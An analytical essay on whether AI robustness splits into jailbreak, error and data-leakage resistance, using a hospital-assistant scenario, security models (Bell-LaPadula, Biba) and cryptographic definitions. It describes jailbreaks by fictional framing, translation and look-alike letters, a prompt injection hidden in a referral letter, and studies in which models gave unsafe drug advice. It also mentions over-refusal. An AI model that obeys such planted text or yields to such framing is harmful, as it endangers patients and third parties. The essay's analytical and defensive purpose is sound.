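# Is AI robustness one property or several? Jailbreak resistance, error resistance and data-leakage resistance compared

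## What is called robustness, and how to tell one property from several

In artificial intelligence, robustness is a system's ability to keep behaving acceptably when its inputs or surroundings change. For the language models behind chat assistants, people use the word for at least three abilities. Some mean that users cannot talk the model into breaking its rules. Others mean that it still answers correctly when a question is misspelled, incomplete or oddly phrased. Security specialists often include keeping private data private. Using one word for all three tends to obscure the open question of whether they are one ability or several.

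Published definitions disagree about what counts as robustness. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, define it as maintaining specified acceptable behaviour when inputs or operating conditions change, and they give privacy a separate entry in their glossary. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, use the word for withstanding both security and privacy attacks, and they exclude inaccuracy that arises without an attacker from their scope. A leaked medical record is therefore a standard robustness failure under the second definition but not a robustness failure under the first. Joshi, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, criticise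 the habit of reducing robustness to whether someone can extract unsafe responses.

*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) proposes specifying two things whenever the word "robustness" appears: robustness *of what* and robustness *to what*. The paper limits the first to performance on the system's task. If the first is extended to include rule-keeping and secrecy, then jailbreak resistance, error resistance and data-leakage resistance appear distinct by definition, but this doesn't establish whether they occur together in practice.

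### A hospital's assistant

Developers first train a language model on an enormous body of text to predict the next word or word fragment. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of good example answers, and adjust it again using human ratings of its output. In these later stages they also teach it to refuse harmful requests, typically by training it on examples of such requests paired with refusals. A hospital that adopts the model adds standing instructions, called the system prompt, which users normally do not see. It may also connect the model to a document store, so that software fetches relevant passages and adds them to the model's input. If the hospital lets the model operate tools, such as a booking system, engineers call the result an agent. As Vassilev and colleagues point out, instructions and data reach the model through the same channel, as one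 stream of text.

Imagine that such an assistant serves patients, relatives and staff, and has a bad week.

*Jailbreak resistance* is a system's ability to keep to its content and conduct rules when the user tries to make it break them. For example, a user asks a hospital's assistant how to keep an elderly relative sedated without the relative noticing. The assistant refuses, as the hospital's rules require, but explains how when the user presents the same request as research for a crime novel. This is a jailbreak, and *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists fictional framing among the techniques to expect in health care. The attacker is the user, the victim is the relative, and the failure is an answer that the rules forbid, which does more harm if it is accurate.

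*Error resistance* is the ability to stay correct on unusual, noisy or shifted inputs when nobody is attacking. It fails, for example, when a father asks an AI model for the dose of a fever medicine, misspells its name, and gets the dose of a different drug. The failure is a wrong answer, and the victim is his child.

Joshi and colleagues gave three models health-related texts with typing errors, sound-alike words ("heel" for "heal") or missing words. Performance held steady or improved in 151 of 270 combinations of model, task and type of error, and fell to less than half in 15. Missing words did the most harm. The MIT News article *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* describes a study in which Abinitha Gourabathina and colleagues altered patient messages in nine ways, such as adding typos, extra spaces or dramatic wording, without changing the clinical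 facts. Across four models, including GPT-4, advice to manage the problem at home rose by 7 to 9 percent. The two findings are compatible because Joshi's group counts a loss of under 5% as stable, and even a small loss can consist mostly of dangerous errors.

*Leakage resistance* is the ability not to reveal protected information, whether it comes from the training data, the system's instructions or other people's documents. For example, a stranger claims to be a ward doctor and asks for a patient's latest results, and the assistant shares the patient's record. The stranger is the attacker, the patient is the victim, and the failure is disclosure.

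Wednesday's incident was both a leak and a jailbreak, since the hospital had presumably told the assistant to keep records confidential. But leaks also occur when nobody persuades the system of anything. *Evaluating privacy leakages in LLM-driven ambient clinical documentation* tested models that write up consultations from a transcript. Every model copied private details about third parties into its notes, and an instruction to protect privacy reduced the leaks without ending them. Models can also leak their training data. *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models* reports that models memorize rare and unique sequences at much higher rates than common text, which increases the risk for people with unusual medical histories.

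On Thursday a patient asks for a summary of a referral letter. Someone has hidden a line in the letter that tells the assistant to recommend a particular drug, and the assistant recommends it. This is *prompt injection*: a third party hides instructions in material that the system reads on a user's behalf. The attacker is whoever planted the line, and the user, who was Monday's attacker, is now the victim. (Many writers also use the name for a user's own attempts to override the system prompt. Vassilev and colleagues call those "direct" and the hidden kind "indirect".)

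Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, simulated such tampering by adding instructions to patients' messages before they reached three small commercial models. The models gave the unsafe recommendation in 102 of 108 dialogues, compared with 4 of 108 without tampering. In a small follow-up with larger 2025 models, hidden text led GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to recommend thalidomide during pregnancy in all five runs each, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in four of five.

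Prompt injection is a route of attack that can lead to different kinds of failure. The planted line could just as easily have produced forbidden advice or sent the patient's record to an outside address. So resistance to prompt injection is not a fourth property of the same sort as the other three.

### Some working vocabulary

A *threat model* describes who the attacker is, what they can see and change, and what counts as their success. Wei (2024), in *Paradigms and Robustness*, separates attackers who hold the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), those who can only fine-tune it, and those who can only type prompts. Wei thinks developers can probably do little against attackers who hold the weights. It is therefore hard to assess a claim of jailbreak resistance without knowing what access the attacker is assumed to have.

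The usual measure is the *attack success rate*, the share of attacks that a judge counts as successful. The judge may be a person, another model or a list of refusal phrases, and this choice can affect the rate more than any other factor. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. The attack succeeded in 96.0% of cases when any response without a stock refusal counted as a success, and in 2.7% when a second model graded how specific and convincing the response was. They read 50 selected responses from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

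The number of tries also matters. If each independent try succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*, so a 1% chance per try becomes about 60% over 90 tries. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, conclude that two rates can be compared when the quantities they measure are comparable and each rate measures its quantity accurately. Testing whether jailbreak rates and leak rates are correlated across many models requires at least that these conditions hold among the jailbreak rates and among the leak rates.

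An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has slightly altered to make a model get it wrong. Goh and colleagues give the example of a question about lethal doses in which someone replaces a few Latin letters with look-alike Cyrillic ones to get past a safeguard. Adversarial examples are hard to classify because there is an attacker, as with the crime novel, but the outcome may be a plain mistake, as with the misspelled medicine. *Adversarial training* means training a model on attacked inputs so that it resists such attacks.

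*Membership inference* means deciding from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. If the data came from an HIV clinic, membership alone reveals the diagnosis. The method works because models often assign higher confidence to text from their training set. *Pop Quiz Attack* (2026) notes that this signal is hard to isolate in large language models because their training sets are so large and overlap with other text.

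*Over-refusal* means declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) contrasts a question about how to shoot someone with a question about where to shoot a good photo. A model that refuses both is right to refuse the first but over-refuses the second.

### Four questions

The claim that jailbreak resistance and error resistance are one property could mean four things, and evidence for one may not be evidence for the others.

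One test is implication, meaning whether every system that has one property must also have the other. A single counterexample shows that it need not. An assistant that replies "Please call the ward" to every message never gives forbidden advice or reveals a record, but it also never gives a correct dose. So neither jailbreak resistance nor leakage resistance implies error resistance. It is fair to exclude this example by restricting the claim to useful assistants, but even among those, error resistance does not imply leakage resistance. An assistant with excellent medical knowledge and no check on who is asking will read every misspelling correctly and give any stranger the patient file they ask for.

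Two properties are **associated** if, across the systems people actually build, those with more of one tend to have more of the other. Whether they are associated is a statistical question, and the answer can change with the choice of systems.

**Shared cause.** Does one mechanism produce both properties? Even if it does, it may improve one and worsen the other. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* that refusal training ties refusals to verbal cues in the harmful examples, and that some of those cues are harmless. The same learning then makes a model refuse more attackers but also more people with harmless requests, such as photographers.

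**Shared remedy.** One test is whether the same intervention improves both properties. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) groups safety with robustness, and security with privacy, because the members of each pair share defences, but it still treats safety and robustness as distinct. A shared remedy doesn't prove that two properties are one, because it can improve both even when they have no common cause. For example, a pharmacist who read every reply before it was sent would catch both forbidden advice and wrong doses, even if the two had unrelated causes.

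The figures below are invented. Capability means general skill at ordinary tasks. The other columns give the percentages of jailbreak attempts that fail, misspelled questions that get a correct answer, and record-extraction attempts that yield nothing.

| Model | Capability | Jailbreak resistance | Error resistance | Leakage resistance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| P | 40 | 45 | 50 | 74 |
| Q | 55 | 58 | 62 | 60 |
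| R | 70 | 69 | 74 | 79 |
| S | 85 | 83 | 88 | 67 |
| S without refusal training | 85 | 12 | 88 | 67 |

Among P, Q, R and S, the correlation between jailbreak resistance and error resistance is above 0.99. Suppose this is because, among models with refusal training, more capable ones are better at both seeing through disguised requests and working out what misspelled words mean. Then the association is real, and capability is a shared cause. But the last row has high error resistance and almost no jailbreak resistance, so error resistance does not imply jailbreak resistance. Including that row lowers the correlation to about zero. The remedies also differ, since greater capability raises both scores but refusal training affects only jailbreak resistance. Leakage resistance is related to neither, because in this example it depends on how each hospital set its access rights.

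A single robustness score would be a poor guide for such a hospital. P and S without refusal training both average 56 across the three resistance columns, but P is mediocre at most things, while S without refusal training is excellent at pharmacy work and will help almost anyone sedate a relative. Testing one property is better only if its association with the others holds for the model being tested, and a buyer who looked only at error resistance could not tell the two versions of S apart. Owotogbe and colleagues make the general point for auditors that evidence from one type of change does not establish robustness to every other type.

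The law gives little help in choosing the tests. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but Tamponi and colleagues find that it sets no metrics or acceptability thresholds. A single defence is enough only where the failures share a remedy. An identity check on requests for records would have stopped Wednesday's stranger, but it would not have prevented the father from getting the wrong dose.

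## How security and dependability engineering divide the ground

Engineers were classifying computer failures long before the first chatbot jailbreaks. They usually separated two kinds of failure because different people caused them, or because a defence against one did not prevent the other. Their taxonomies are therefore some evidence about whether jailbreak resistance, error resistance and leakage resistance are one property.

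### The classical goals of security

The best-known division dates from the era of shared mainframes. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes three kinds of violation: an unauthorized person reads stored information, changes it, or stops authorized people from using it. The corresponding goals are *confidentiality*, *integrity* and *availability*. *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, 1993) illustrates them with a payroll. Confidentiality means employees can't find out the boss's salary, integrity means they can't change their own, and availability means the paychecks are printed on time.

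None of these goals implies the others. Saltzer and Schroeder point out that a saboteur can change information without seeing it. Their other example, firing a bullet into a computer, denies its use to everyone but presumably discloses no information.

In their account, an act is unauthorized if it goes against the wishes of whoever controls the information. They thought the biggest complication was that the intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user. A patient who uses a valid login to get someone else's record is an intruder in this sense, because permission to use the system doesn't cover every use of it.

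Many systems of the time had features that prevented mistakes, but a determined user could still reach every file. Saltzer and Schroeder accepted that these features made accidental breaches unlikely, but held that it would be wrong to credit the systems with any security. They also explained that good everyday performance is weak evidence of security, because normal users seldom try the unwanted paths to information that a flaw opens, so the flaw goes unnoticed. For example, a hospital's assistant could answer dosing questions correctly for a year without anyone learning whether it would give a patient's record to a stranger.

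### Accidents and attacks

Security specialists studied attackers, while a separate community of dependability engineers studied breakdowns. In 2004, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues tried to bring both into one framework in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. According to them, dependability engineers had realized that faults without malicious intent were only part of the problem, and security specialists that they had concentrated too much on confidentiality.

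Their central idea is a chain of causes. A *fault* causes an *error*, which is a wrong state inside the system, and an error may lead to a *failure*, which is incorrect service. An external fault can do harm only if the system already has a *vulnerability*, an internal fault that lets it in. When the father misspelled the fever medicine, the misspelling was the external fault and the model's poor handling of misspelled drug names was the vulnerability. The error was that the model matched the name to a different drug, and the failure was the wrong dose.

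Avižienis and colleagues then classify faults by eight two-way distinctions, such as whether a fault arose during development or use, whether it came from inside or outside the system, and whether somebody intended harm. These allow 256 combinations, of which they judged 31 likely. A malicious fault from outside is an attack. A typing mistake is also external and human-made, but it is neither malicious nor deliberate, so this classification treats error resistance separately from attack resistance.

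The attributes of *dependability*, roughly the ability to avoid unacceptable failures, are availability, reliability, safety, integrity and maintainability. Security needs confidentiality as well as integrity and availability. An attack or an accident can damage any of these attributes, so what a fault damages is a separate matter from what caused it.

Jailbreak, error and leakage resistance do not fit neatly into this division because they are defined by different criteria. Error resistance is defined by the cause of the failure, which is something other than an attack, while leakage resistance is defined by the damage, which is that somebody learns a secret. Jailbreak resistance involves both a cause, a hostile user, and a result, a broken rule. This is why the stranger who posed as a ward doctor could commit a jailbreak and cause a leak in one message.

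The paper also defines robustness as dependability with respect to external faults. This definition covers both the crime-novel jailbreak and the misspelled medicine name. Read strictly, it excludes the leaked record, because confidentiality is not among the paper's five attributes of dependability.

Their classification allows security and dependability failures to share a cause. They see an obvious similarity between an intrusion and a physical disturbance that "exploits" a lack of shielding, since in both cases something external acts on an existing weakness. If a model misreads certain characters, a bad scan or an attacker can cause the same failure, and fixing the weakness would stop both.

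Remedies that leave the weakness in place may work less evenly. A standard way to protect against breakdowns is to run a computation several times on identical equipment and compare the results. Avižienis and colleagues consider this adequate for hardware, on the assumption that components fail independently, but unsuitable for repeatable design faults, which every copy shares. By the same reasoning, comparing answers from three copies of an assistant might catch an occasional dosage error, but a jailbreak that exploits a weakness from training would probably work on all three.

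They also note that some attributes conflict, such as availability with safety and availability with confidentiality. Over-refusal is a familiar example, as when an assistant puts safety ahead of availability by refusing a nurse's routine question about sedatives.

### Rules that run in opposite directions

Work on military computing gave the conflict between confidentiality and integrity an exact form. In *Secure Computer Systems*, Bell and LaPadula (1973) set out to describe a secure computer mathematically. Sandhu gives a simplified version of the Bell-LaPadula model and a story that shows why it was needed.

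Tom lets Dick read a private file but wants to keep it from Harry. Dick opens the file in a text editor that Harry supplied. Hidden code in the editor copies the contents into a new file and gives Harry permission to read it. A list of who may read Tom's file does not prevent this, because Dick is allowed to read the file and to share any file he creates.

The Bell-LaPadula model gives every file and every running program a secrecy level. A program may read only files at or below its own level and write only to files at or above it, so information can move up but not down. When Harry's editor runs at the level of Tom's file, it cannot write a copy where Harry can read it. The write rule applies only to programs, because the model assumes that people with clearance will not leak secrets on purpose. A language model that obeys a line planted in a referral letter resembles Dick's editor because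 it has its user's access but follows somebody else's instructions.

MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), the source of the Biba model, addresses the corresponding problem for integrity, the danger that untrustworthy material will contaminate trustworthy material. In the model's strictest version, a program may read only files at or above its own integrity level and write only to files at or below it.

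| Model | A program may read a file only if | A program may write to a file only if |
|---|---|---|
| Bell-LaPadula (secrecy) | program's level ≥ file's level | program's level ≤ file's level |
| Biba (integrity) | program's level ≤ file's level | program's level ≥ file's level |

Suppose a hospital gives each program and file a single numbered level and uses it for both purposes. A program can read a file only if the program's level is at least the file's level and also at most the file's level, so the two must be equal. The same holds for writing, so no information passes between levels.

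MITRE gives the example of a database of interstate transport routes. Many unimportant programs use it, but military logistics would depend on it in a national emergency, so everyone should be able to read it and almost nobody should be able to change it. No single secrecy level achieves both. A hospital's table of drug doses poses the same problem. To let every program read the table, the hospital must give it the lowest secrecy level, but the secrecy rules then allow only programs at that level to change it. A hospital that enforced only these rules, even perfectly, could keep every secret and still let the programs with the least clearance change its dosing table.

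The clash arises from using one ordering for both secrecy and integrity. Sandhu shows that it goes away if each file has a separate label for each, and reports that several products for the military worked this way. He also shows that "high" and "low" are only names. If the integrity scale is inverted, Biba's rules become Bell-LaPadula's, so software that can enforce one model can enforce the other, even though neither confidentiality nor integrity implies the other.

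Separate labels can still block useful work. If the hospital gives its assistant a high integrity level and gives outside letters a low one, the assistant cannot read the letters. That would have stopped Thursday's planted line, but it would also have stopped the patient from getting a summary. MITRE describes a gentler policy, in which a program may read anything, but its own integrity level drops to that of the least trustworthy thing it has read. The assistant could then summarize the letter but could no longer change a prescription. (Some designers of AI agents now label data in a similar way.) MITRE disliked this policy because a program could lock itself out of files it needed until it was restarted. It preferred the strict version but conceded that some users would find it too cumbersome. As late as 2000, *A New Mandatory Security Policy Combining Secrecy and Integrity* (Karger, Austel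 and Toll) proposed a replacement for Biba's model that was meant to overcome its drawbacks.

The two models are also less symmetrical than the table suggests. Purdue University's *Access Control*, a set of lecture slides, notes that a program cannot leak a secret it has never read, but it can introduce bad information without reading anything. Protecting integrity therefore requires trusting the program itself. MITRE also acknowledges that its rules do little against accidents. They govern who may change what, so they cannot help when a program that is authorized to answer gives the wrong dose. For incorrect programs, MITRE instead recommends verifying the program before anyone relies on it.

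### From files to models

Vassilev and colleagues applied the classical goals to machine learning. For predictive systems, such as those that classify images, their 2025 taxonomy covers attacks on availability, integrity and privacy. For generative systems, they add a fourth goal, *misuse enablement*, in which an attacker deliberately gets around the owner's restrictions on the system's use. They classify jailbreaks under this goal. Prompt injection is a method of attack, and their index lists it under all four goals.

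In their account, some jailbreaks exploit a mismatch between two parts of training. The request, perhaps in Morse code or a less common language, is unlike anything in the safety training, but the model has still learned to understand it. Such a jailbreak is partly a failure on unusual input, because the habit of refusing does not carry over to the odd phrasing. But it also depends on the model understanding that phrasing, so the skill that lets an assistant cope with a misspelled question might also let it follow a disguised harmful one. If so, the same skill would improve error resistance but could weaken jailbreak resistance.

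The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also separates accidents from attacks. Under Article 15, robustness covers resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and redundancy is one way to achieve it. Cybersecurity covers resilience to attempts by unauthorised third parties to exploit a system's vulnerabilities, including through adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality.

The table below applies each scheme's definitions to the hospital's incidents and to the consultation notes in which models copied private details about third parties.

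| Incident | Classical goal violated | Dependability taxonomy | NIST attacker goal | Article 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User gets sedation advice by mentioning a crime novel | Disputed | Malicious external fault; safety | Misuse | Disputed |
| Father misspells a medicine and gets the wrong dose | None | Accidental external fault; reliability and safety | Out of scope | Robustness |
| Stranger posing as a doctor gets a record | Confidentiality | Malicious external fault; confidentiality | Privacy | Cybersecurity |
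| Planted line changes a drug recommendation | Integrity | Malicious external fault; integrity and safety | Integrity | Cybersecurity |
| Notes include a relative's private details | Confidentiality | Accidental internal fault; confidentiality | Out of scope | Robustness, if anything |

Vassilev and colleagues start from what an attacker wants, so their scheme omits the leak in the last row because no attacker caused it, even though the relative loses just as much privacy. An auditor who tested only for the attacks in their scheme could pass a system that leaks private information in every consultation.

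The number of categories also varies with the purpose of the list. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists eight objectives: the classical three plus safety, privacy, fairness, accountability and control over what an agent may do. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses nine dimensions, including separate ones for security, privacy, false statements and shifts in the input, and leaves deliberate misuse out of scope. Because surveys draw up their categories differently, separate labels are not enough to establish separate properties.

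A taxonomy cannot show that two properties vary independently. Hospitals record height and weight separately, but tall patients still tend to weigh more. Finding out whether secure systems also tend to be reliable requires measuring both properties in many systems, and Avižienis and colleagues wrote in 2004 that their field had no consensus on how to measure either. MITRE guessed that a person trusted not to divulge information is unlikely to sabotage it, and considered it impractical to rate the two kinds of trustworthiness separately. It therefore gave files two independent levels but based both of a person's levels on much the same judgement. It offered no data for this guess, and what holds for officers with a security clearance may not hold for language models.

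### Where a jailbreak belongs

Monday's user, who got accurate advice on sedating a relative, was allowed to use the assistant. Vassilev and colleagues would call the exchange misuse, but it could also reasonably be called an integrity failure.

MITRE's 1977 definition of integrity best supports that case. Under it, a system has integrity if people can trust it to keep to a well-defined code of behaviour, whatever the code's merits. The assistant's code ruled out such advice, and the user got it to break the code. Even Vassilev and colleagues' definition of an integrity violation seems to fit, because the attacker forces the system to misperform against its intended objectives and produce output that serves the attacker's objectives. The user's valid login doesn't count against the case either, since Saltzer and Schroeder's intruder may be a legitimate user.

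On the other side, the user did not change the model's weights, the system prompt or the patient records, so the conversation would not have triggered rules about who may modify what. The advice was also correct. In presentation slides on the taxonomy, Vassilev describes integrity violations more briefly as attacks that "cause incorrect model output". By that description, a jailbreak that produced useless sedation advice might violate integrity while one that produced dangerous and accurate advice would not, which seems the wrong way round.

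This was not a breach of confidentiality, even though the user obtained something the hospital wanted to withhold, because the information was not secret. The hospital does not control general knowledge about sedatives, which is in any pharmacology textbook, and it would presumably be happy to explain sedation to the same user before an operation. It refused here because it did not want to help with the user's purpose.

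Vassilev and colleagues justify the remaining category, misuse, by saying that techniques for getting around restrictions are often common to different models and kinds of misuse, so researchers can study them without settling which uses are harmful. But they also say that many of these techniques work for other goals, such as extracting private data, which makes this a weak reason for a separate category. A better reason is the victim's position. The relative never used the assistant, and it held no data about her. The assistant could be accurate, unaltered, available and discreet and still help to harm her, so a tester who checked only the classical goals would have no reason to look for this failure. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang address the same problem by placing "policy bypass" under safety. The 2004 taxonomy could also have covered misuse, since it recognizes both malicious faults and failures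 of safety.

Misuse is therefore the better label for Monday's incident, and the choice may matter in law. Article 15's cybersecurity provision refers to unauthorised third parties. A hospital could argue that a patient with a valid login is not one and that a deliberate trick is not an error or fault, so the incident falls under neither heading. A regulator who read "unauthorised" as Saltzer and Schroeder did would disagree.

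Other jailbreaks are failures of integrity or confidentiality. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang observe that once a model has tools, a jailbreak can turn into a command to read, write, send or execute. If a user talks the assistant into cancelling another patient's appointment, that is an integrity failure, while talking it into revealing the patient's record is a breach of confidentiality, as it was with Wednesday's stranger. A researcher who counts the revealed record as both a jailbreak and a leak will find some correlation between jailbreak resistance and leakage resistance even if nothing else connects them.

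## How cryptography learned to separate secrecy from tamper resistance

Listing disclosure and alteration separately in a taxonomy does not prove that a system can prevent one and still allow the other. Cryptographers made such proofs possible by defining each security goal exactly enough to prove or refute claims about it. The textbook *The Joy of Cryptography* (2021) describes breaking the "nebulous concept" of security into confidentiality, authenticity and integrity.

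### Hiding a message

Encryption uses a key to turn a readable message, the plaintext, into a ciphertext. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt with a published key, but only the holder of the matching secret key can decrypt. Early public-key schemes relied on functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse without the secret key.

Goldwasser and Micali (1982), in *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker Keeping Secret All Partial Information*, argued that an encryption function can be hard to reverse and still be insecure. It may be hard to reverse on random numbers but easy on English sentences, or it may hide the message as a whole but reveal part of it. Partial leaks mattered because they wanted to play poker by telephone, where revealing even the suit of a card would ruin the game.

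*Probabilistic Encryption* (Goldwasser and Micali, 1984) sets out a stronger requirement, called *semantic security*. Anything an attacker can efficiently compute about the message from the ciphertext, they must also be able to efficiently compute without it. This adapts Claude Shannon's older idea of perfect secrecy, under which intercepting a ciphertext doesn't change the probability of any possible message. Semantic security only has to hold against attackers with a realistic amount of computing time, so an attacker with unlimited time could still learn something about the message.

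Goldwasser and Micali also proved that this requirement is equivalent to one about a guessing game. The game has three steps:

1. The attacker sees the public key and picks two messages of equal length.
2. A referee tosses a coin to choose one of them, encrypts it and hands over the ciphertext, called the challenge.
3. The attacker guesses which message it contains.

This is a *security game*, a contest with fixed rules that no efficient attacker may win noticeably more often than a stated baseline. Here the baseline is one half, because anyone can guess blindly. Bellare, Desai and colleagues (1998), in *Relations Among Notions of Security for Public-Key Encryption Schemes*, define the attacker's *advantage* as

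advantage = 2 × (probability of a correct guess) − 1.

An attacker who guesses blindly has an advantage of 0, one who is right 75% of the time has an advantage of 0.5, and one who is always right has an advantage of 1. A scheme passes if every efficient attacker's advantage is negligible, meaning that it eventually falls below 1/*k*, 1/*k*², and every higher power of 1/*k* as the key length *k* grows. The messages must have equal length because encryption isn't meant to hide length.

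Letting the attacker choose the messages makes the test strict. Even if a ciphertext revealed only a card's suit, the attacker could pick a heart and a spade and win every time. Any public-key scheme that always turns the same message into the same ciphertext also fails, since the attacker can encrypt both messages and see which result matches the challenge. Goldwasser and Micali therefore used coin tosses in the encryption, so that each message has many possible ciphertexts.

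### Paying 900 instead of 100

Winning this game does not show whether an attacker can change a message. The one-time pad, the simplest cipher with perfect secrecy, is an example. The sender and recipient share a key, a random string of bits as long as the message, and use it only once. The sender flips each message bit where the key has a 1 and leaves it alone where the key has a 0. The recipient applies the same key to undo the flips.

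Suppose a company sends its bank the order "PAY 100". Computers commonly store the character 1 as the eight bits 0011 0001, or 31 in hexadecimal, and the character 9 as 39, which differs by one bit. If the randomly chosen key for the 1 is 5A and someone on the line flips that bit, the following happens:

| Stage | Bits | Hex | Character |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Company's original | 0011 0001 | 31 | 1 |
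| Key | 0101 1010 | 5A | |
| Ciphertext sent | 0110 1011 | 6B | |
| Ciphertext after the flip | 0110 0011 | 63 | |
| Bank's decryption | 0011 1001 | 39 | 9 |

The bank pays 900. The attacker had to know or guess where the amount was and that it began with a 1, but learned nothing from the ciphertext. The intercepted 6B could equally well have been a 9 encrypted with the key 52, and since every key is equally likely, it is no evidence for either digit. An eavesdropper's advantage in the guessing game is exactly 0, even with unlimited computing power. The textbook chapter *What cryptographic guarantees does encryption provide?* uses the same cipher to show that attackers can usefully alter messages they cannot read, and calls the opposite intuition "completely wrong".

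For the reverse case, suppose the company sends "PAY 100" unencrypted, together with a *message authentication code*. This is a short tag that the company computes from the message and a secret key it shares with the bank. The bank recomputes the tag and rejects the order if the two don't match. The security game for such a code is about forgery: the attacker may see tags for messages of their choice and wins by producing a valid tag for a new one. If the code is sound, nobody on the line can turn the 100 into 900, but everybody can read it. (They could also send the same order twice, which takes a further defence to prevent.)

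The one-time pad has secrecy without tamper resistance, and the tagged message has tamper resistance without secrecy. Neither property implies the other.

### Tampering with what one cannot read

In *Non-Malleable Cryptography*, Dolev, Dwork and Naor gave encryption a separate definition of security against this kind of tampering. A scheme is *non-malleable* if an attacker who sees a ciphertext cannot use it to produce a different ciphertext whose plaintext is meaningfully related to the original plaintext. The definition excludes exact copies because no scheme can prevent an attacker from copying a ciphertext. The conference version, *Non-malleable cryptography*, mentions contract bidding as one application, since a firm might want to undercut a rival's encrypted bid without being able to read it.

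Dwork and Naor, in *Non-Malleability*, illustrate the problem with a coin toss. Alice encrypts a random bit with a judge's public key, and then Bob does the same. The judge decrypts both bits and announces 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. Bob can't read Alice's bit, but if he can turn her ciphertext into an encryption of the opposite bit, he can submit that as his own and the result will always be 1.

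Goldwasser and Micali's own scheme is semantically secure, but it still lets Bob flip a bit that Alice has encrypted. A toy version uses remainders after division by 21. The ciphertexts 1, 4 and 16 are remainders of square numbers and stand for the bit 1. The ciphertexts 5, 17 and 20 are not, and stand for the bit 0. The public key includes one of these non-squares, say 5. If Alice encrypts 1 as 16, Bob multiplies it by 5 to get 80, which leaves a remainder of 17 and stands for 0. If she encrypts 0 as 20, he gets 100, which leaves a remainder of 16 and stands for 1.

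Anyone can tell squares from non-squares when the number is as small as 21. The real scheme replaces 21 with the product of two large secret primes, and its secrecy rests on the assumption that nobody can efficiently tell them apart without knowing the primes. Bob can flip the bit without telling them apart, because multiplying by the non-square flips it whether it is 0 or 1.

### When secrecy and non-malleability coincide

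By the late 1990s cryptographers had several definitions of secure encryption but did not fully understand how they were related. Bellare and colleagues organized the definitions by pairing each goal with each kind of attacker. The goals were non-malleability and indistinguishability, which means that no efficient attacker has a real advantage in the guessing game. All the attackers can encrypt whatever they like with the public key, but they differ in their access to decryption. The weakest attacker has no access, while a "lunchtime" attacker can have ciphertexts decrypted only before receiving the challenge, like someone using a colleague's computer over the lunch break. The strongest can also have ciphertexts decrypted afterwards, except for the challenge itself.

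This makes six definitions, and for every pair the paper settles whether one implies the other. The table gives the answers for attackers of equal strength.

| When the attacker can have ciphertexts decrypted | Non-malleability implies indistinguishability | Indistinguishability implies non-malleability |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Yes | No |
| Only before the challenge | Yes | No |
| Before and after, except the challenge | Yes | Yes |

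Cryptographers prove that one property implies another by showing how to convert any attack on the second into an attack on the first. Suppose an attacker can win the guessing game 80% of the time. The attacker can then break non-malleability by running the same attack on the challenge, flipping every bit of the message it picks and encrypting the result with the public key. Whenever the guess is right, the new ciphertext contains the original message with every bit flipped, which is a meaningful relation. This works 80% of the time, while the same procedure would match an unrelated message drawn from the same pair only 50% of the time. Any scheme that leaks enough to win the guessing game is therefore malleable, which means that non-malleability implies secrecy.

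That result doesn't apply to the tagged payment order, which everyone could read and nobody could alter, because the proof needs an attacker who can encrypt. Anyone can encrypt with a public key, but only the company and the bank can make valid tags. Bellare and colleagues report Oded Goldreich's observation that non-malleability does not imply indistinguishability when sender and recipient share a secret key and the attacker cannot get messages encrypted. Even the "Yes" answers in the middle column depend on what the attacker can do.

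The "No" answers require a *separation*, a proof that one property does not imply another, given by a system that has the first but not the second. Bellare and colleagues start with any scheme that keeps messages indistinguishable against a lunchtime attacker. They modify it to encrypt the message and, separately, a copy with every bit flipped, then send the two ciphertexts side by side. The recipient decrypts the left one and ignores the right. An attacker can tamper with the message by swapping the ciphertexts, so that if the message was 1010, the recipient reads 0101.

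The proof must still show that the new scheme keeps its secrets. One can change the pair, one half at a time, from encryptions of one message and its opposite to encryptions of another message and its opposite. An attacker who could notice either change could break the original scheme, so each change alters the attacker's behaviour by only a negligible amount, and the two together also have a negligible effect. The only assumption is that some scheme with the starting property exists, since otherwise there would be nothing to separate.

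Presumably nobody would send messages this way. The proof still holds, since a contrived counterexample is enough, but it leaves open whether the two properties are associated in the schemes people actually use.

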